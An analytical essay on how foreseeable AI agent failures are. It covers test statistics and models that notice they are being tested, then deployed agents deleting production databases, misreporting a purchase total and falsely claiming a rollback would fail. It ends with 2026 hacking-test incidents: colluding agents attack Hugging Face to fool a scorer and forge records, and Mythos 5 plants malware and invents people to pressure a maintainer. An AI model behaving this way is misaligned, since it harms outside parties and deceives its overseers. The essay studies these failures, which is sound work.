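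### Random and systematic errors

Testers can find a mistake that an agent makes every time, and someone can write a rule against it, but a mistake that appears in only some runs is harder to catch.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two kinds separately. They split a model's error into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance

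They then calculated the share of the error that is random. A share of 0 means the model's mistakes never vary, and a share of 1 means they are entirely inconsistent.

In their programming tasks, the error depends on which automatic checks the agent's code passes. If the code passes a check in a fraction p of runs, the error is 1 − p. The systematic part of that error, the squared bias, is (1 − p)², and the random part, the variance, is p(1 − p), so the random share of the error is p. The random part is 0.09 whether the code passes a check nine times in ten or one time in ten, but the total error is 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. On this measure, an agent that improves can have a larger share of random error just because its systematic error has shrunk.

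That arithmetic does not explain the main finding, that errors became more random as models reasoned for longer and took more actions. Longer runs usually come from harder tasks, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short runs at the same task. A clearly larger share of the error was random in the long runs, although accuracy was about the same in both groups. The effect of model size was mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less random on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the random share stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. The models date from 2025 and include Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini.

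Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of more capable systems to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This supports premise 1 for long tasks. The standard remedy for random errors is to make several attempts and combine the answers, which reduced the random share of errors in these experiments. But this works better for questions than for actions. An operator can take a vote among five proposed diagnoses, but a vote comes too late if five agents have already deleted files.

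### Forecasting failures

Models are poor at predicting where they will fail, but people can predict it well from other models' test results. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) describes an experiment with models that handle both images and text. Each model saw two examples of a kind of visual question and estimated its score on 100 new ones. The average estimate was about 84% whether the model had answered both examples correctly, one of them or neither. In the main experiment, these estimates identified the harder of two kinds of question in 52% of pairs, barely better than guessing. Other choices of examples raised this to between 58% and 68%. The average results of other models identified the harder kind in 94% of pairs.

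Rare behaviours are harder to forecast because a small test may contain no examples of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by estimating the probability that each query in a small test will produce the behaviour. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request nearly every time may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of answering it. The researchers fit a trend to the ten riskiest queries and extend it to the much larger number of queries that the model will receive in deployment.

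Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴) of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance (10⁻³). Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent falls from 4 to 3. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in queries also multiplies the exponent by 0.75, giving 2.25 at 10,000 queries and about 1.69 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then have about a 2% chance of producing the behaviour, even though no test query had more than a 0.1% chance.

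Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, using queries for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also gave a model 100,000 different standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or avoid being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. When no instruction in the small test made the bad choice more likely than not, the average error was 0.14.

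A later study, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), applies related statistics to 7,725 queries (309 originals in 25 wordings each). Estimates from 30% of the queries were good enough to model the risk in the remaining 70%.

This work counts against the broadest reading of premise 1. Researchers can sometimes estimate how often a behaviour will occur before anyone has seen it, much as an insurer can estimate next year's house fires without knowing which houses will burn. But a factor of ten is a wide margin for a hospital or a power grid. The forecasts also assume that queries in deployment resemble those in the test, and Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt to the model and people may use it in new settings. A multiple-choice answer about avoiding shutdown also may not reflect what an agent with real tools would do.

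### What a clean test can rule out

Most organisations will run an agent many times and count the failures. Even if they find none, they learn less than they might think.

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of runs, independently each time. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. For large n, this limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean about 1,000 failures in 100,000 runs.

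The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot show that. An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 97% chance of completing a 300-run test without a failure, and would fail about ten times in 100,000 uses. The US aviation target is no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To show with the same confidence that a system meets that target, a tester would need about three billion hours without such an error.

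Benchmarks are far smaller than this. Five runs at each of the 26 airline tasks make 130 runs, so even an agent that broke no rules in any of them could have a violation rate of about 2.3%. The real uncertainty is greater, because a tester learns less from five attempts at one task than from attempts at five different tasks. The formula also applies only if the test resembles real use. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* quotes a December 2026 statement in which OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty, saying it wants its models to behave as intended "across far more situations than we can ever test".

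### Models that suspect a test

Repeating a test does not fix it if the model behaves differently in the test than in deployment. Recent models often mention in their reasoning that they might be in a test. OpenAI finds that they notice clues such as inconsistent tool replies, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular action, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

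An OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, as reported by Infobae, found that six models all heeded warnings less often in a test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The more obvious worry is the reverse, that a model will behave well in the test and badly afterwards. The real-use figures came from similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

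How the models interpreted the test's purpose may explain this. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the aim as heeding warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they took the aim to be resisting malicious instructions planted in the text, which would be a reason to ignore a warning. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample. Still, their result means that a test can overstate the danger as well as understate it, and nobody can correct for the error without knowing its direction. According to Infobae, OpenAI also found that each generation of models is better at spotting tests, so newer models may recognize a simulation as artificial even if older ones did not.

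The same doubt applies when a new model does better on a safety test than its predecessor. Suppose one agent often uses files from outside its sandbox, an enclosed computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems, and its successor almost never does so in the same test. The developers may have changed the behaviour, which would weaken premise 2, because an agent that stays within its sandbox cannot damage systems outside it. Or the successor may just be better at recognising when it is being tested.

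To find out, researchers have to compare the test results with records of what the model does in deployment, as Hsu and Arnesen did for Codex. That requires following what agents do in real use, which may be getting harder. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and its results indicate that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

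## What have agents broken in ordinary use?

Much of the public evidence about deployed agents comes from users who lost something and posted about it, and from the companies' replies. These accounts vary in quality, but several are detailed enough to show the agent's task, its privileges and the extent of the damage. They also help to distinguish behavior nobody could have foreseen from damage that occurred because the agent had a privilege it should not have had. Advocates of restriction tend to conflate the two.

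### Rules that were only instructions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-English requests. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and had told the agent not to proceed without approval. The agent deleted the production database anyway. This database stored the application's real data, with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

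The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. This was wrong, and Lemkin got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", and NDTV quotes him promising a refund and an investigation. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

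The user and the company agree on the main facts of the case. The agent could change production data while it was still developing the application, and no technical barrier enforced the freeze. Anyone who knew this could have foreseen a loss like the deletion of the database, though not the day it would happen.

OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, caused a much smaller loss earlier that year. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking it to find the cheapest dozen eggs for delivery. He logged it in to grocery services without thinking about the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then switched to another service and bought a dozen for $13.19. Delivery, fees and a tip brought the bill to $31.43, but Operator reported it as $19.68. The eggs arrived,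 and Fowler mentions no refund.

OpenAI had foreseen unwanted purchases, and its launch announcement, quoted by Futurism, said Operator should ask for approval before submitting an order. The company told Fowler that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that it was examining why Operator "occasionally" failed to ask. That word suggests OpenAI knew of other cases. The evidence for this incident is strong because it includes a first-hand account, an alert from the card company and an admission by the developer.

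An instruction to ask first can also disappear during a run. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told the agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting on an email inbox. Yue had tested the agent on a dummy inbox, but the real one was much bigger, according to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026). By Yue's explanation in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the agent lost the instruction when it summarised its conversation history. It kept deleting emails until Yue switched off the computer. Yue called this a "rookie mistake", though a careful person who had tested the agent first could also make it.

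### Privileges that nobody had checked

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what followed:

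1. The agent ran into a mismatch between login credentials.
2. It looked for an API token, a kind of password that programs use, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
3. It used the token to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The command deleted the storage volume that held the production database, along with the backups on the same volume.

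The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data, but it eventually recovered all of it.

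Crane and Railway agree about the command and its effect, but Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens did exist, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, while deletions sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has since applied the delay to both.

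Why the agent deleted the database is less certain. When Crane asked it for an explanation, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. A model's explanation of an earlier action is also generated text, so it may not describe what caused the action.

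This case supports premise 2, that people cannot foresee which systems an agent will damage, better than the Replit case does. Only someone who knew both that the token could delete a volume and that an agent could find it could have foreseen the damage, and apparently nobody knew both. PocketOS knew where the token was but not that it could delete a volume, while Railway knew what such a token could do but not that an agent could find this one.

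In late 2025, a Greek photographer and designer whom the press calls Tassos M was using Google's Antigravity, a coding agent, to make a program that sorts photographs by rating. To clear temporary files, the agent ran a command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, the command targeted the whole D: drive instead of the project's folder. Attempts to recover the files largely failed, but Tassos had copies of most of them on another drive.

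Tassos had turned on Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without asking the user, and accepted part of the blame. Google told The Register that it was investigating (*Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence*, 2025). Most of the evidence comes from the user's own posts and a video of the agent's console, which Google did not dispute. People have been mistyping the target of delete commands for decades, so the error was foreseeable. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* lists a similar error from 2026, in which an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got the path wrong and ran a delete command on a user's home directory.

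The best-known corporate case is disputed. In mid-December 2025, a service that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending failed for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Employees said Kiro had the same permissions as its operator, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

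Amazon replied that the cause was user error. It said the user had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), which could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Neither account mentions any lost data.

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree less than the headlines suggested. In its reply, Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change, and it had told the newspaper that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence". The newspaper also quotes a senior AWS employee who called this outage and an earlier one small but "entirely foreseeable". If Amazon is right about the permissions, this outage was foreseeable for that reason too. Whether the earlier outage happened remains contested. Amazon at first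 described "both instances" as user error and said the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

### Slow failures

Some failures build up over weeks while everything appears to work. Barbara Booth described two examples in a 2026 CNBC article. In one, a drinks manufacturer's AI system failed to recognise the company's own products after the labels changed to a holiday design. It treated the new packaging as an error and ordered hundreds of thousands of extra cans, and nobody noticed until the warehouse was full, according to Bowling (2026), in *Silent AI Failures Are the Risk Your Business Can't See*. In the other, which IBM identified, a customer-service agent gave unauthorised refunds. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* explains that the agent was trying to get positive reviews, which would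 make this specification gaming.

Both stories are much weaker evidence than the cases of deleted databases. They reached the public through a single news article, and the retellings do not name the drinks company, so outsiders cannot check the losses or find out what the company recovered. It is also unclear whether the system that ordered the cans was an agent built on a language model or older automation.

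A better-documented slow failure involved an AI app that was not an agent. Starbucks used the app to count syrups and milk in its North American coffeehouses, and retired it after nine months. Maruccia writes in *Starbucks tried using AI to count syrup bottles* that sources told Reuters the app missed bottles on the shelf. Starbucks confirmed the withdrawal but said instead that it wanted to standardise how its staff count stock.

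The refund agent needed permission to grant refunds to do its job, so the problem was not simply too much access. A weekly limit on total refunds would still have contained the loss, as would a limit on extra production at the drinks company. Both limits could be set without foreseeing that holiday labels would cause trouble or that the refund agent would pursue good reviews. Backups are less useful here because restoring one cannot remove excess stock from a warehouse or easily recover a refund.

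### Did the tasks need the privileges?

In most of the sudden failures, the agent used a privilege that its task did not require:

| Agent | Privilege that led to the damage | Did the task need it? | What limited the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Changing production data | No, the application was still in development | A rollback |
| Operator | Paying with saved cards | No, but the shop logins included it | The low price of the order |
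| Cursor at PocketOS | Deleting storage volumes | No | The hosting company's own backups |
| Antigravity | Deleting files outside the project | No | The user's copies on another drive |
| Kiro | Changing a live system without a second approval | Possibly the change, but not the missing approval | The small reach of the service |

It is hard to know in advance which privileges to withdraw from an agent. Almost any useful privilege can cause harm, and an agent without any risky ones could do very little. In February 2026, for example, an agent was moving the computing infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, a task that plausibly did require wide powers over it. The agent ran a command that removes every resource listed in a file, but the file was out of date, and the command deleted the production database and its automated backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from a copy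 they held internally.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares this case with Replit's and PocketOS's. In all three, the instructions did not stop the agent, and the data survived in a layer that the agent could not reach. Other incidents did cause data loss. In July 2026 the Russian site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work after someone gave an agent access to a production server.

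The cases therefore support premise 1, that people cannot foresee an agent's next action, more than premise 2. The users did not expect these actions, but in most cases a list of the agent's privileges would have included the system it damaged. PocketOS is the main exception, because the company did not know what privileges its agent had.

### Incident counts and the missing denominator

Collections of incidents are growing, but they count different things. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (November 2026) drew on two public repositories, AIAAIC (2,249 records) and the AI Incident Database (1,505). Most of these records are about AI other than agents. The researchers picked out 979 that might involve agents, then removed 29 duplicates and 255 that did not meet their criteria, leaving 695.

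Other counts are much lower or higher. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists only 44, because it includes only cases in which the agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. The agent both overreached and deceived in 25 of them, but it took no effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs in any of the 44. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker, though Cyera sells security products and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs, had counted 1,664 incidents by August 2026, according to 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a secondary source.

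Individual entries can be wrong or easy to misread. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a monitor that uses AI-generated summaries, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, and it records only what someone has reported publicly, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates harm that happened from harm that researchers showed to be possible. It puts Replit's deletion in the first group. It puts a June 2025 demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data in the second, because no customer was harmed.

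To judge how risky an agent is, a hospital would need to know the number of incidents per run. Even a perfect list of incidents would not be enough to calculate this, because nobody publishes the total number of runs. The 695 incidents would mean about one failure in 1,400 runs if they came from a million runs, but about one in 14 million if they came from ten billion. The number of incidents is uncertain too, because many users never report a failure. If only one incident in a hundred becomes public, the true number is 69,500.

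Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret. 0dev reports 306 incidents for July 2026, 94% more than in June. Agents may have become more dangerous that month, or people may have used them more or reported more of what went wrong. If incidents double while runs triple, the number of incidents per run falls by a third.

Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Outsiders cannot check this with public databases, because a fair comparison requires knowing how many changes agents made, how many changes engineers made by hand, and how many failures occurred in each group. Amazon could presumably get these counts from its own records.

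Incident databases are more useful for learning how agents fail. *The Agent Incident Registry* attributes agent failures to a model's behaviour combined with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority. One well-documented case is enough to show that a particular combination can do damage, and an organisation can check its own systems for the same combination.

### Power grids and hospitals

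None of the failures described here did serious harm in a power grid, a hospital or a comparable service. Amazon's December failure came closest, because so many organisations depend on AWS. A 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, which the Financial Times does not attribute to AI, took many customers' apps and websites offline. But the service that failed in December only helps customers track their costs. The failures described here are a few prominent cases, and the thousands of records in the databases may include worse ones.

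If the databases contained no such case, that would be evidence against the claim that agents already cause frequent disasters in these fields, since a regional blackout would be hard to hide. It would not show that agents are safe there because, as with a clean test, the risks it could rule out would depend on the number of runs. If no hospital had ever let an agent change prescriptions without approval, a clean record would not be evidence about the risk of doing so. The clean record might even be a result of hospitals' caution, which would be a reason for them to stay cautious. Smaller harms could also go unrecorded, because a hospital may keep an incident confidential or blame a slow failure on staff error.

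Fast recovery also matters more in critical fields. PocketOS's booking records were still useful when they came back after more than a day. If a hospital lost its medication records for that long, some patients could be harmed even if every record was eventually restored.

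## What did the 2026 testing incidents show?

In tests during 2026, AI agents attacked organisations unrelated to their tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed such cases between July and September. These attacks went further than the damage in ordinary use, where most of the agents responsible deleted or bought things using access their users had left open to them.

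The agents were doing hacking exercises. In the usual kind, called capture the flag, an agent has to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Developers run these exercises before releasing a model to find out what a criminal could do with it. They switch off the filters that normally block hacking, since the filters would hide what the model can do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

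On 8 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated for the research groups METR and Redwood Research. They found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had managed to communicate, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

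Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in. Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking in. But the agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents obtained the flag, so the flags they already had would have passed.

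One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the group. The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task. Even so, of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI discovered all this after a security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in.

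The inquiry had serious limits, most of which the investigators acknowledge. They spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study. Nearly all their records date from 7 to 13 July, so they miss the agents' earlier messaging during training and most of the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigators could not run the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

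The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to other AI agents. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind 5% of the attackers, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries faked by the agents under test, although every fake the team found was a small and obvious trial. The figure of 1,200 agents is fairly reliable, because a simple text search for agents that used the main message board returned 1,196 transcripts. The account of the agents' motives is less reliable, because it depends heavily on one model's interpretation of what other models wrote.

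### Real companies in place of fictional ones

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, spread over six runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident in September, from a batch of transcripts that the first search had missed. The four were:

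- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
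- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

Google followed on 18 September with a statement from Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, about three companies whose systems Gemini had entered in May (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Adkins said that Gemini had mistaken the three sites for targets within the scope of its test and had stopped hacking in each case (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*). Google says the companies suffered no harm and does not regard the behaviour as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers'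 intentions (Eastern Eye, *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*).

One company, Irregular, built the tests in all of Anthropic's and Google's cases, and in others that Meta and OpenAI disclosed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to a single scenario, whose fictional company turned out to share its name with a real website. Anthropic, however, reports that each of its first three incidents came from a different scenario. Even so, the disclosures are not independent evidence of how often models cause such incidents, because several developers were using the same faulty exercise. Irregular adds that the site lacked several common protections, so most leading models could easily have broken into it.

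### Open internet by design

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. In July, it tested seven models on two exercises, in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions outside the test's scope in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert. It could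 not determine when the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

The published figures invite comparison, and the rates they imply differ by a factor of tens of millions:

| Figures | Rate | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: 10 of 122 runs | 1 in 12 (about 8%) | Every run of two hacking exercises |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only: 9 of 43 runs | 1 in 5 | The same exercises, for one model |
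| Anthropic in July: 6 of 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 | Hacking tests that might have had internet access |
| Anthropic in September: 7 of about 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million | Tests and training of many kinds |
| OpenAI: about 700 of 1,200 agents | 7 in 12 | Only agents that were already exchanging messages |

Anthropic's proportion of incidents was thousands of times lower in September than in July because the company had widened its search to hundreds of millions of transcripts. A first pass flagged only 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. The drop does not show that Anthropic's models became thousands of times safer. OpenAI's proportion is high because it was based on a narrower group of agents. The 700 attackers would make up a few per cent at most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched.

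AISI's 8% is an average over very different models. GPT-5.6 Sol went out of scope in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44. With only 44 runs, the true rate for those five could be as high as nearly 7%. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found them and reused what it had left behind.

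None of these rates carries over to deployment either. An agent in a capture-the-flag exercise is told to attack something, unlike an agent that handles refunds. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), hacking tests favour models that persist and find creative ways around obstacles, and testers run these tests many thousands of times. The runs can also be very long. Anthropic's seven lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, which leaves a lot of time for something to go wrong.

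The missing filters also matter. Anthropic applied the hacking filters from Claude Fable 5, a released model, to the records of its first three incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. The agents could also reach the internet in every one of these tests, because Irregular or its customers made a mistake, because AISI chose to allow it, or because OpenAI's agents found a way out.

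Impossible tasks made the agents' behavior worse. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Faulty instructions had a similar effect in some of AISI's runs, although other agents there went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

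Some of these conditions occur in real work. An ordinary task can be impossible because the agent lacks the right password, and PocketOS's agent responded to a similar problem by looking for credentials elsewhere. Some of Anthropic's partners also use Mythos 5 without its hacking filters. The rate of such incidents is probably much lower in deployment than in these tests, but nobody can calculate the deployment rate from the test results.

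### Did the models take the targets for real?

Anthropic's first view, in July, was that its models had followed the evaluation's instructions, mostly while mistaken about their surroundings. Models in a capture-the-flag exercise are instructed to attack, and Anthropic had told them that nothing they could reach was real. On this view, if a model attacked a real company, the main fault lay with the people who had left the connection open. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Opus 4.7 was already an exception, since it recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real and carried on.

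By September, Anthropic had become much more critical. Its first assessment had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning, and Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation. To test that explanation, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic also restarted the model from points partway through the incident, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

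The second experiment is stronger evidence against the July account. If a mistaken belief alone had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. The mistake still played some part, because clear proof stopped the model.

In July, Anthropic took the research model that stopped by itself as a tentative sign that more advanced models respond better. But when Anthropic restarted that model from the same part of the run, it usually went on attacking. A forecast based on the one real run would usually have been wrong, which directly supports premise 1, that people cannot foresee an agent's next action.

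Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, it is hard to know how often they would take such actions on a real network.

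These are Anthropic's findings about its own products, and METR has agreed to investigate the same incidents independently. Still, the September assessment is easier to believe because it is less favourable to the company than the one it replaced.

### What people had and had not foreseen

Gaming a test is a form of specification gaming, which researchers have known about for years. OpenAI gives the example of a program from about a decade ago that was meant to win a boat race but went round in circles collecting points. Anthropic had described both recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier assessments of its models, and it regards the 2026 incidents as more serious cases of the same failings. The software developer Simon Willison thought AISI's incident followed naturally from the open internet and the missing filters. Writing after the incident, he called the attacks "entirely unsurprising"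 (Willison, 2026).

OpenAI had more specific warnings. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes agents leaving messages for one another during training in May. Later that month, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents had improvised a message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the response had not understood why the messages mattered. OpenAI now accepts that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

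People at OpenAI had seen a small version of the July incident about six weeks before the attack, but they did not realize how far it could go.

Anthropic's tests before release gave less warning. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. It had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises in respecting boundaries, and found only a small difference between them in tests. It released the version without the extra exercises because employees found it more usable, a decision it now considers a mistake.

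Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, later listed five things she had got wrong before the inquiry began:

- Scale: Cotra had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had started several others. There were about 1,200 separate agents.
- Communication: she had suspected that reports of agents leaving each other notes were a garbled account of something routine. The agents had set up several message boards.
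- Aim: she had thought they wanted to steal the answers to their tasks, which they could already produce.
- Cooperation: agents took risks with their own tasks to help others, sometimes under pressure from them.
- Concealment: the agents worked hard at altering the records of their own actions. They were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, but people might have relied on the same records.

These mistakes were about an attack that had already happened, so they are not failed forecasts. Cotra knew of the attack only from OpenAI's brief first statement and some press reports. But she studies AI risk professionally, and even knowing that an attack had happened, she pictured a much smaller and simpler one.

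OpenAI's own explanation has a similar gap. The company names four patterns behind the incident. Two were familiar: cheating and persisting with tasks that look impossible. The other two were unauthorised communication and a tendency for agents to adopt one another's goals. OpenAI believes the communication grew out of training that allowed agents to work together, so a useful skill had spread to situations where it was unwanted.

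AISI says the activity was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called the Mythos 5 case its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. Theorists had described this kind of deception, but AISI had not expected it to reach a stranger's inbox during a routine test.

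The type of behaviour was therefore mostly foreseeable, although the cooperation between agents was less so. OpenAI did not foresee the scale, although it had the evidence to predict it better. The targets were the hardest to anticipate. They included a platform that might hold clues about a scorer, a company whose name happened to make it a target, and a security firm whose scanner installed the wrong package by chance.

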